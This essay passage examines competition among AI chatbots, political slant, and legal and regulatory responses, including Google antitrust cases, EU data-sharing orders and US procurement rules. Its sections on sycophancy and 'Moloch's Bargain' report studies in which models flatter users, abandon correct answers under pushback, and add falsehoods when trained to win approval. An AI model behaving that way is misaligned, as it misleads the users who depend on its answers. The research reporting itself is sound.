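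Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice Mehta allowed. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' warning that Google can use the profits of its past misconduct to buy new defaults unless the court bans it from paying to be the default. Google argues that it won by competing on the merits. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9.

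### Who pays for the news

Grounding works only if someone reports the news. Publishers used to let Google copy their pages because Google sent them readers. Now Google often puts an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above the links, and many people read no further. To keep its articles out of these summaries, a publisher also has to leave Google's search results, and few can do without the readers Google still sends.

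Publishers' representatives cite estimates that AI summaries reduce visits from search by 15 to 25 percent. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, claimed its sites had lost more than a third of their traffic. *Business Insider* cut about 21 percent of its staff in 2025, citing falling traffic, and the *Washington Post* laid off a third of its staff in 2026, partly for the same reason. Google says the summaries lead people to search more and give them new ways to discover articles. Newspapers' advertising revenue had already fallen from $49 billion in 2006 to $9.8 billion in 2022, before the summaries existed, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

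Stucke hoped that a lawsuit by Penske might succeed, but Mehta dismissed it in September 2026, along with one from the education company Chegg (PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). He had already dismissed a suit by two newspaper publishers in March. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, points out that Mehta rejected only the legal theories these companies chose. She would instead treat Google as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that sellers have to accept its terms. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, wants AI companies to sue as well, because Google can get content cheaply and its competitors can't get it on the same terms.

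The harm extends beyond Google's products. If a farming weekly lays off its only reporter, every chatbot, including the farmers' own, loses the stories she would have written.

### More sellers of attention

Stucke doesn't think breaking Google's hold on search would be enough. Companies funded by advertising earn more the longer people stay, and he argues that divisive and false content often keeps people longer than careful reporting. More competition for attention could then make the information worse.

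Stucke's evidence comes from social media. In a study of nearly 126,000 news stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, false stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. In a six-week experiment with 742 people in 2022, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some participants, who spent about 9 percent less time a day on Facebook and more on sites the extension didn't filter, such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. Another study, of 51,680 political videos on TikTok, found that partisan videos got about twice as much engagement as others. Videos with insults or threats got only 2.3 percent more interactions, a much smaller effect than Stucke suggests.

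Unlike a feed, a chatbot that sells subscriptions or charges by the task doesn't earn more when anger keeps users on it longer, although it may still gain by agreeing with them. Stucke's argument applies best to assistants that depend on advertising. He is particularly worried about Meta, which says it will tailor its assistant to how each user thinks about the world. He would first use privacy and consumer law to restrict advertising based on personal data, and only then rely on antitrust law to increase competition.

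### Getting in front of users

Even with a good chatbot, the farmers would enter a market in which one product has most of the users. Barnett cites figures from the web analytics company Statcounter for the United States in December 2025: ChatGPT had about 75 percent of chatbot use, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4 percent, Perplexity 7.4 percent and Gemini almost 6 percent. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares:

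75² + 9.4² + 7.4² + 6² ≈ 5,800.

The American government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. This market was as concentrated as one with about 1.7 equal competitors, which is equal to 10,000 divided by its index. Copilot also used OpenAI's technology, so the supply of models was more concentrated than the list of brands suggests.

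These shares are a year old, and market leaders can fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib note that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist of AI in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Barnett notes that the iPhone and Android phones destroyed the businesses of Nokia and BlackBerry. But the challengers in these examples had billions of dollars to spend or soon raised them.

Barnett also accepts that a company can sometimes protect its position by bundling. In the 1990s Microsoft included a free browser with Windows and made it hard for its rival Netscape to reach users by other routes. A newcomer would have needed an operating system as well as a browser to compete on equal terms. Google's position on phones raises a similar problem. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) states that Gemini has full access to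 Android, but rival assistants have only restricted access to key functions. Sixty percent of mobile users in the European Union have Android phones.

In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 of these functions to rivals, according to BTW Media. From July 2027, users should be able to open another assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies to messages. Britain's competition authority has proposed adding AI assistants to the screens where people choose a default search engine. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* reports that OpenAI wants more assistants to qualify, while the search company DuckDuckGo fears that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. A choice screen that lists the most popular assistants would help OpenAI compete with Google but would not help the farmers.

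### Safety rules

Laws meant to make AI safer can also keep new developers out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments for the leading developers, with outside testing and government evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself, Axios reported.

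The charge is plausible because compliance costs are proportionally higher for smaller training runs. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. Amodei's company could therefore benefit from such a rule even if he believes it is necessary.

Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier developers, however, so the effect on smaller ones would depend on where the law set the threshold. If it were high enough, the farmers would have nothing to file, and a waiting period that applied only to the leaders would give followers time to catch up. The farmers could still suffer indirectly if regulators stopped a company from releasing the weights of a powerful model, because nobody could then adapt it.

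Supporters of safety rules can argue that easy entry also lets in dangerous systems, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. A chatbot that presents unusual views on farming doesn't need to be good at breaking into computers, but the general-purpose model it is built on may be. Rules that apply only to models with dangerous abilities would therefore reduce the variety of AI systems less than rules that apply to every developer, although they could still leave the chatbot's developers with an older or weaker model to start from.

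### Opening up search and computing

The European Union has gone furthest in opening up search. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with rival search engines. At first, Google left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months. Google said this removed at least 90 percent of distinct queries. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, and a full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. PPC Land reports that only one company signed up and had bought only a small sample.

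The Commission's July 2026 order requires Google to share fresher and more detailed data from January 2027, at a price based on Google's costs. Google can keep its algorithms secret. The order also covers chatbots that search the web, which Google had argued were not search engines. Google has asked a court to suspend the order, saying that it puts Europeans' privacy at risk, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The Commission replies that its safeguards protect personal data. The privacy concern is serious because the rare queries that would help rivals most can also reveal the most about the people who typed them.

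This order, like the one that opened up the Associated Press, removes a private barrier without regulating what anyone says. The farmers probably wouldn't qualify for the data themselves, because Google may turn away applicants that are neither established companies nor credible newcomers. But they would benefit if the order helped Brave or another company sell them better search results.

Stucke would go further and have American states pass laws modelled on two bills that Congress considered in 2021 but never brought to a final vote. One would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The other could force Google to choose between owning the leading search engine and owning an AI model that relies on it. Separating the two would end the conflict of interest but leave the search engine just as dominant, and Gemini's users might get worse answers. American judges have also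 been reluctant to break up Google. In a separate case about its advertising technology, a judge in Virginia ordered the company to change its conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

Antitrust cases may also be too slow for this market. The government filed the search case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the appeals were still undecided at the start of December 2026.

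Barnett, like Goldstein and Salib, would mostly leave AI companies alone for now. Barnett fears that restricting partnerships would leave model development to the largest platforms, the only companies that could pay for it. Goldstein and Salib argue that regulating AI companies like utilities would slow innovation, because officials can't predict which technical approach will work. They even see an advantage in having only a few leading companies, if brief periods of high profit encourage companies to take risks. But they judge the market by price, quality and innovation, and a market could do well on all three while every product leaves out the same point of view. They also deliberately limit their analysis to the market for models, so their argument that models are easy to copy is compatible with Stucke's argument that good search is hard to copy.

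Governments could also provide computing power. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would achieve much, given how much private money is already going into AI. That is a good argument against building a public rival to ChatGPT, but a weaker one against helping groups that investors have no reason to fund, such as a university working in a minority language. Computing time would help the farmers retrain and run a model, but they would still need news and users. Officials would also need a way to choose among applicants without judging their politics, perhaps by drawing lots among those that meet a technical standard.

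## How people choose and use AI systems

Even if the farmers launch their chatbot, the public may not end up better informed. That depends on whether users compare AI systems and reward accuracy, and surveys and experiments have begun to measure both.

### Using several chatbots

Many people already use more than one chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 49 percent used chatbots, 44 percent used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. The ChatGPT and Gemini shares add up to roughly 69 percent, 20 points more than the share who used any chatbot, so at least 20 percent of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, must use both. The share who use two or more chatbots of any brand is presumably higher, since Copilot and Meta AI also have a fair number of users.

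Surveys of enthusiasts give much higher figures. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent of 170 active users had at least two chatbots, and just over half had three or more. In a survey for *LLMartini* (2025), a project on comparing and combining the answers of several models, 93 percent had at least two. But 72 percent of those respondents used language models more than five times a day, while only about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot at least once a day.

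These figures count the products people use, but they are weak evidence of whether people compare them. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes consumers who switch between chatbots according to the task. Someone might plan holidays with Gemini and write letters with ChatGPT, but ask only ChatGPT about the minimum wage and so get just one system's answer on that subject.

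Some people who use several chatbots may simply be looking for a better one. Among the 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more models were less satisfied with Claude. Comparing chatbots this way is good for competition, since a company that disappoints its users can lose them. It does less for balanced information, because people may stop looking once they find a favourite.

### The assistant that is already there

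People often use AI systems they didn't choose. In the Pew survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did. The search company chose the model for these readers, who at most chose the search engine.

Phones have a similar effect. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that among people who had used a built-in assistant, 40 percent used ChatGPT, 40 percent Gemini and 37 percent the older Google Assistant. It attributes the narrow spread to distribution, because people tend to use whatever their phone offers. This is convincing for Google Assistant, which came with Android phones for years, but less so for ChatGPT, whose maker had no phone operating system of its own.

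ChatGPT benefits from a different sort of default because most people try it first. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, only 9 percent of ChatGPT users had switched from a competitor, compared with 31 percent of Claude users and 8 of the 19 Mistral users. Newcomers therefore grow largely by persuading people to leave the chatbot they started with. They have had some success, since ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half in March 2026. But many people have no particular reason to switch, especially if they can't see what is wrong with the answers they already get.

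### News, and the links underneath it

Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that use for news isn't rising in Britain or the United States. In the Pew survey, 13 percent of American adults got news from chatbots.

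People who use chatbots for news mostly follow the news closely already. Weekly use of chatbots for news is 18 percent among the heaviest news consumers and 7 percent among those who look at the news once a day. It is also high at the political extremes, at 16 percent among people who are very left-wing and 15 percent among those who are very right-wing. These users probably see plenty of other news, though not necessarily from the other political side. This gives some support to the marketplace argument, because a person who also reads a newspaper or watches television can notice when a chatbot's account differs, even if she never opens a second chatbot.

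The most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42 percent of chatbot news users do. A third ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable, and 35 percent say they like that it brings together stories from different outlets. Both can help readers who wouldn't otherwise compare sources. But readers then rely on the chatbot's comparison, so any bias it has can affect which outlets they trust.

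People can check a chatbot's answer by opening the original articles. Across 27 countries and territories, only 4 percent of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because it includes people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9 percent of people in those places used them for news, so about four in nine of these users say they click through regularly, though people probably overstate such habits. Those who do click are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story.

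### A preference for being agreed with

If you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just you, it will probably agree that they are. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that it will probably also agree if you ask whether they are getting shorter. Researchers call this "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them even when an independent judgement would serve them better.

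In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

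Participants who used the flattering chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other group described theirs that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusions in an enlarged study of 2,405 participants, published in *Science* under the same title.

That experiment compared an agreeable AI with a critical one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In the study, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots about personal matters. One agreed with them, another set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33 percent it would have received in an even split. They tended to say that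 it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

This result is a problem for the marketplace argument because these users compared three systems side by side, and most of them picked the flattering one. But people may reasonably want sympathy when they ask for advice about a difficult sister and facts when they ask about tax policy.

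In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and brief conversations with the agreeable ones left them more extreme and more certain. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In the surveys of slant, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans agreed about which way unlabelled answers leaned. People seem much worse at spotting slant when a chatbot is talking to them about their own opinions, which is when they would need to spot it to make an informed choice of system.

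In these experiments, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because they felt validated, but their views became more extreme because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. A developer could perhaps keep a chatbot courteous but have it present a wider range of facts without losing many users.

### How much flattery the market wants

Two studies suggest that users' demand for agreement levels off well before the point where a chatbot agrees with everything. If users always rewarded more agreement, companies would compete to supply it until their chatbots reached that point.

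In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its correct answers. Under this pressure, the model was right 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions (the default), and 8.7 percent when told to agree with users as much as possible. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of these three versions or a mildly flattering one. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the default. But they didn't rate the most agreeable version or the mildly flattering one significantly higher than the default.

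Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants who used a version of an AI model instructed to be more sycophantic enjoyed it less, thought it less useful and were slightly less keen to use it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary version in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model on sale, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

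Companies may therefore have settled at roughly the amount of flattery that users like. That is better than competing to flatter users more and more, but it gives a company little encouragement to flatter them less. By Naveed and Fain's measure, the default model gave up many correct answers when users objected, and a company that fixed this risked seeming rude. Participants could see that the blunter version disagreed more but couldn't see that it was more accurate. They might have judged it differently if they had later learned which version was right.

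### "Moloch's Bargain"

Models can please people in ways other than flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models become less truthful when developers train them to win people over.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with two versions of each. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

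They then set each trained model against its original self on 1,024 new items per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for falsehoods against the source material. The second method gave these results:

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
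| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and those people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

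The absolute rates stayed low despite large relative increases, including a 189 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for approval doesn't always reduce accuracy. The models were also small, and the audience was mostly simulated.

I find it most telling that the experiment's audience compared two messages every time. Comparison didn't protect them because they had nothing to check the messages against. They also never opened the package and found that the case wasn't silicone. A real shop would get complaints and returns, and a rival campaign might expose a false claim. Later checks of this kind reduce slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, but a chatbot's political answers may never face one.

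Commercial developers face a milder version of the same pressure when they train on users' ratings, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

Slant would matter less if people ignored or resisted it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which.

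In one task, participants learned about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81 percent of first questions asked what the policy was, and only about 6 percent of participants sought the chatbot's opinion. Participants' views still shifted towards the chatbot's bias in most comparisons. Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot became more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to those policies than Republicans who used the neutral one.

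In the other task, people acted as a mayor and divided a budget between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Nearly half asked for the chatbot's opinion. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

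These results show how much can depend on which chatbot a person uses. They also offer some support for neutrality through diversity, because participants listened to a chatbot from the other side. A variety of systems would be useless if people only accepted arguments they already agreed with. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and people who choose for themselves may seldom pick one that disagrees with them.

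*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers gave models randomly assigned instructions, counted the factual claims in each conversation, rated their accuracy and measured people's attitudes afterwards. Instructions that led a model to make more claims tended to persuade people more. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

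*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that chatbots often outperform professional debaters, largely by producing many more facts and arguments. A reader who could check one statistic from a human debater is unlikely to check twenty from a chatbot. If parties and campaign groups each offered a chatbot built to persuade, the public would hear several sides, but each of these chatbots could be less accurate than an ordinary one.

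### Where accurate answers win

Ordinary chatbots can leave people better informed despite their flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as forecasting share prices, dividing up investments or choosing whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked with an ordinary chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one.

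The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who used it moved away from their first leanings on average, and their accuracy on questions with a right answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the chatbot did better than about 55 percent of those without it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their first leanings.

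The likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contains information people hadn't considered. The finding is the best evidence here that chatbots can correct mistakes, but it may not apply to partisan disputes. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from ordinary models on attitudes to four polarised political issues. Chatbots that challenged people did make them less extreme and less certain, but people liked those chatbots least.

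Accuracy should help a company most when its customers soon find out whether the answers were right. Programmers, for example, can see that code doesn't work when they run it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can use many companies' models. New models gained users quickly. Demand for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon exceeded demand for every other model in the comparison, without a matching fall in demand for any of them. Developers also used several models for coding and didn't treat any single one as the best.

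These customers can switch easily, use several suppliers and test what they buy, which is close to what the marketplace argument requires. But the usage figures can't separate the effect of accuracy from those of price and speed, and one of the Gemini models whose use grew fast was free at the time. Voters may benefit a little from programmers' high standards, since companies sell related models to both. A model that gets better at finding and checking information for programmers may also get election dates right more often, but programmers have no reason to switch models over a one-sided account of the minimum wage.

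### Labels and side-by-side answers

If people can't recognise slant themselves, someone could tell them about it. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for AI systems, modelled on food labels. It would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic policy, social policy and attitudes to the establishment, rather than give a single score. It would also describe likely sources of bias, including the training data and the people who built and tested the model. Because political divisions vary, a system would need different labels for different countries and languages. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

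Evidence on whether such warnings work is discouraging. In the 2024 experiment with biased chatbots, participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Neither finding proves cause and effect, since noticing the bias wasn't randomly assigned, and the people who noticed it may have had the conversations where it was most blatant.

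General warnings about AI do no better. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that telling participants an answer came from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are already "aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways", but participants still trusted the flattering versions more. However, none of them saw a label stating a particular chatbot's political leaning, so researchers would need to test such labels directly.

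A label showing a chatbot's political leaning might help people more before they start a conversation than during it. Someone who learns that her chatbot leans left could open another one for a second opinion, or a school could offer two with different leanings. But she could just as easily use the label to find a chatbot that agrees with her.

The label would also need to show how far a system shifts towards each user's opinions, as some did in Timoneda's tests, because an average of its answers would hide the shift. As a simple test, testers could ask the same questions on behalf of users with opposite politics and publish the difference between the answers. They would have to repeat the test after every major update, given how much Grok changed within a year.

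Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot show several "personas" at once, each answering from a different perspective, so that users can compare answers without opening another app. This addresses the main weakness of relying on people to make comparisons themselves, which is that most won't take the trouble. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested such ideas with automated measures and expert ratings, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would read all the answers or just the one they like.

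The personas would also typically come from one model, so they could all repeat its factual mistakes. Readers would be more likely to notice a mistake if they saw answers from rival companies' models side by side, as on the test website in *LLMartini*, at least when the models don't share the mistake.

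## What governments may do about AI viewpoints

In the United States, a law requiring AI companies to label their chatbots' political leanings, or to show rivals' answers beside their own, would raise the legal question of whether a chatbot's answer is speech and, if so, whose speech it is. American courts have barely begun to address this question.

### Whose words they are

The best-known ruling comes from a case that had nothing to do with politics. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google,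 AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*, quotes her remark that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. (An LLM is a large language model.)

The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but that she let the company defend its users' right to receive it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that she got it wrong, since these chatbots communicate with people in words.

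Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia state court had ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court applied ordinary libel law and gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Neither case tested a law about AI systems' political answers.

Courts could eventually treat a chatbot's answers as the developer's expression. The argument for this is strongest where the developer has chosen a viewpoint. A company that writes principles and trains a model to follow them does something like what Facebook does when it arranges a feed, which the majority in *Moody* regarded as expressive. But nobody at the company picks the individual sentences, and much slant gets into a model by accident. Protection that depended on the developer's intention would favour deliberate slant over accidental slant. If courts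 accept the argument, government restraint would become a firm legal rule, and the public would have to rely on competition to correct a biased chatbot.

A second possibility is to protect the user's right to receive answers, as Conway was willing to do. *Lamont* was about a Chinese magazine, so the same reasoning could protect an American who wants to read DeepSeek's answers. This right offers less protection against a law that requires chatbots to add material. In *Red Lion*, the Court relied on listeners' rights to uphold a duty to broadcast replies, and a state could argue that chatbot users likewise gain from hearing both sides.

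The third possibility is that a chatbot is a product with no speaker. A state could then set standards for its answers, much as it sets safety standards for kettles, and Holmes's argument would lose most of its legal force. His reasoning would still apply, because an official who decides which political answers are defective is as fallible as one who prosecutes people for leaflets. Some constitutional limits might still apply too. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a government may punish libel but may not punish only libel that criticises the government. A court could apply the same principle to a product standard that targeted one side's opinions.

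### Google's own words in Munich

A German court has given a clearer answer, though on liability rather than political bias. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams and shifting company names. In May 2026 the Munich regional court held Google directly responsible (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overviews as Google's own content, so the company couldn't use the legal protections for hosts and search engines.

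PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasoning. The overviews use their own wording, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. If the law treated them as search results, victims of an invented claim would have no remedy, because they would have no original author to sue. The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. Its order is an interim injunction, and Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

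American companies face a similar trade-off. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post. A company that calls its chatbot's answers its own expression will find it harder to claim that protection. A federal appeals court applied this logic to TikTok in 2024, relying on *Moody* to conclude that the videos an algorithm recommends are TikTok's own speech.

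Liability could supply some of the incentive for accuracy that markets don't. A company that has to pay for false statements about identifiable people and businesses has a reason to check them, even if its users never notice the mistakes. But nobody can sue over a one-sided account of the minimum wage. Companies may also stop answering questions about rich people who sue often, and a €250,000 fine would hurt a small developer much more than Google.

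Libel claims can give a plaintiff influence over a model's politics. Meta's AI falsely linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. When Meta settled with him in August 2025, it made him an adviser on political bias in its AI.

### The government as a customer

The US government has so far responded to chatbots' political answers mostly through its own purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump issued in July, tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, to put accuracy first and to admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

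The order gives reasons that even people who dislike its language might take seriously. It states that Americans will increasingly learn about the world from AI, so ideology built into a model can mislead a great many of them. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures, and another that would not produce images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, and it presents its rules as a way to spend public money well.

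Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, with an important exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily find out about. Vendors can meet the disclosure condition by sharing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Taken alone, the exception would let a company sell the government a model with an openly disclosed political outlook. But the preceding requirement still calls for a neutral tool, which Fisher and colleagues argue nobody can build.

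The budget office issued its guidance that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and of its known risks
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

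An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance mentions tests with pairs of political prompts, like those Anthropic used on Claude. Agencies may also ask what a developer changed to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover both Chinese censorship rules and European regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor pays for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

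Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05 Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the principles to that department's contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has been writing a standard contract clause. The budget office had dropped the reference to DEI when it restated the neutrality principle, but the GSA's March draft restored it, as Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) shows. In June the GSA proposed a heavily revised version. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that its requirements would extend through the whole supply chain, including to developers that never signed a contract with the government.

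Critics fault these rules for opposite reasons. Hickok (2026) thinks they are too weak, because vendors evaluate their own models and existing contracts get little scrutiny. The rules may also give officials too much discretion, because nobody has defined how much slant is too much, and a model can pass one test and fail another. Trump's order also lists only one side's ideas as ideology, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Both criticisms could be right, since a rule that agencies rarely enforce can still give an official grounds to drop a company whose politics he dislikes.

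The rules could also affect the public's chatbots. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company would rather not build a separate one for the government. The order covers how a developer makes a model as well as how an agency sets it up, so the cheapest way to comply may be to change the model for all users. The guidance reduces this pressure by listing customisable instructions among the controls agencies can consider. If an agency can get what it wants by adding its own instructions, the public version can stay as it is.

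A rule about which AI model government employees use is easier to defend legally than one that shapes what the company tells everyone. The Supreme Court gives the government wide freedom to decide what it pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a funding condition that required groups fighting HIV/AIDS to adopt the government's opposition to prostitution as their own policy.

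### Letters from a state prosecutor

State officials have investigated AI companies over the viewpoints their chatbots express. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded documents about how the companies trained their systems and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers who expected objective answers.

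States can punish false advertising, and a company that advertises its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party may well be deceiving its customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion. To use the ranking as proof of deception, Missouri would need to establish the correct order, which would make the state the judge of a political argument. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with evidence that a company had lied about its instructions or test results.

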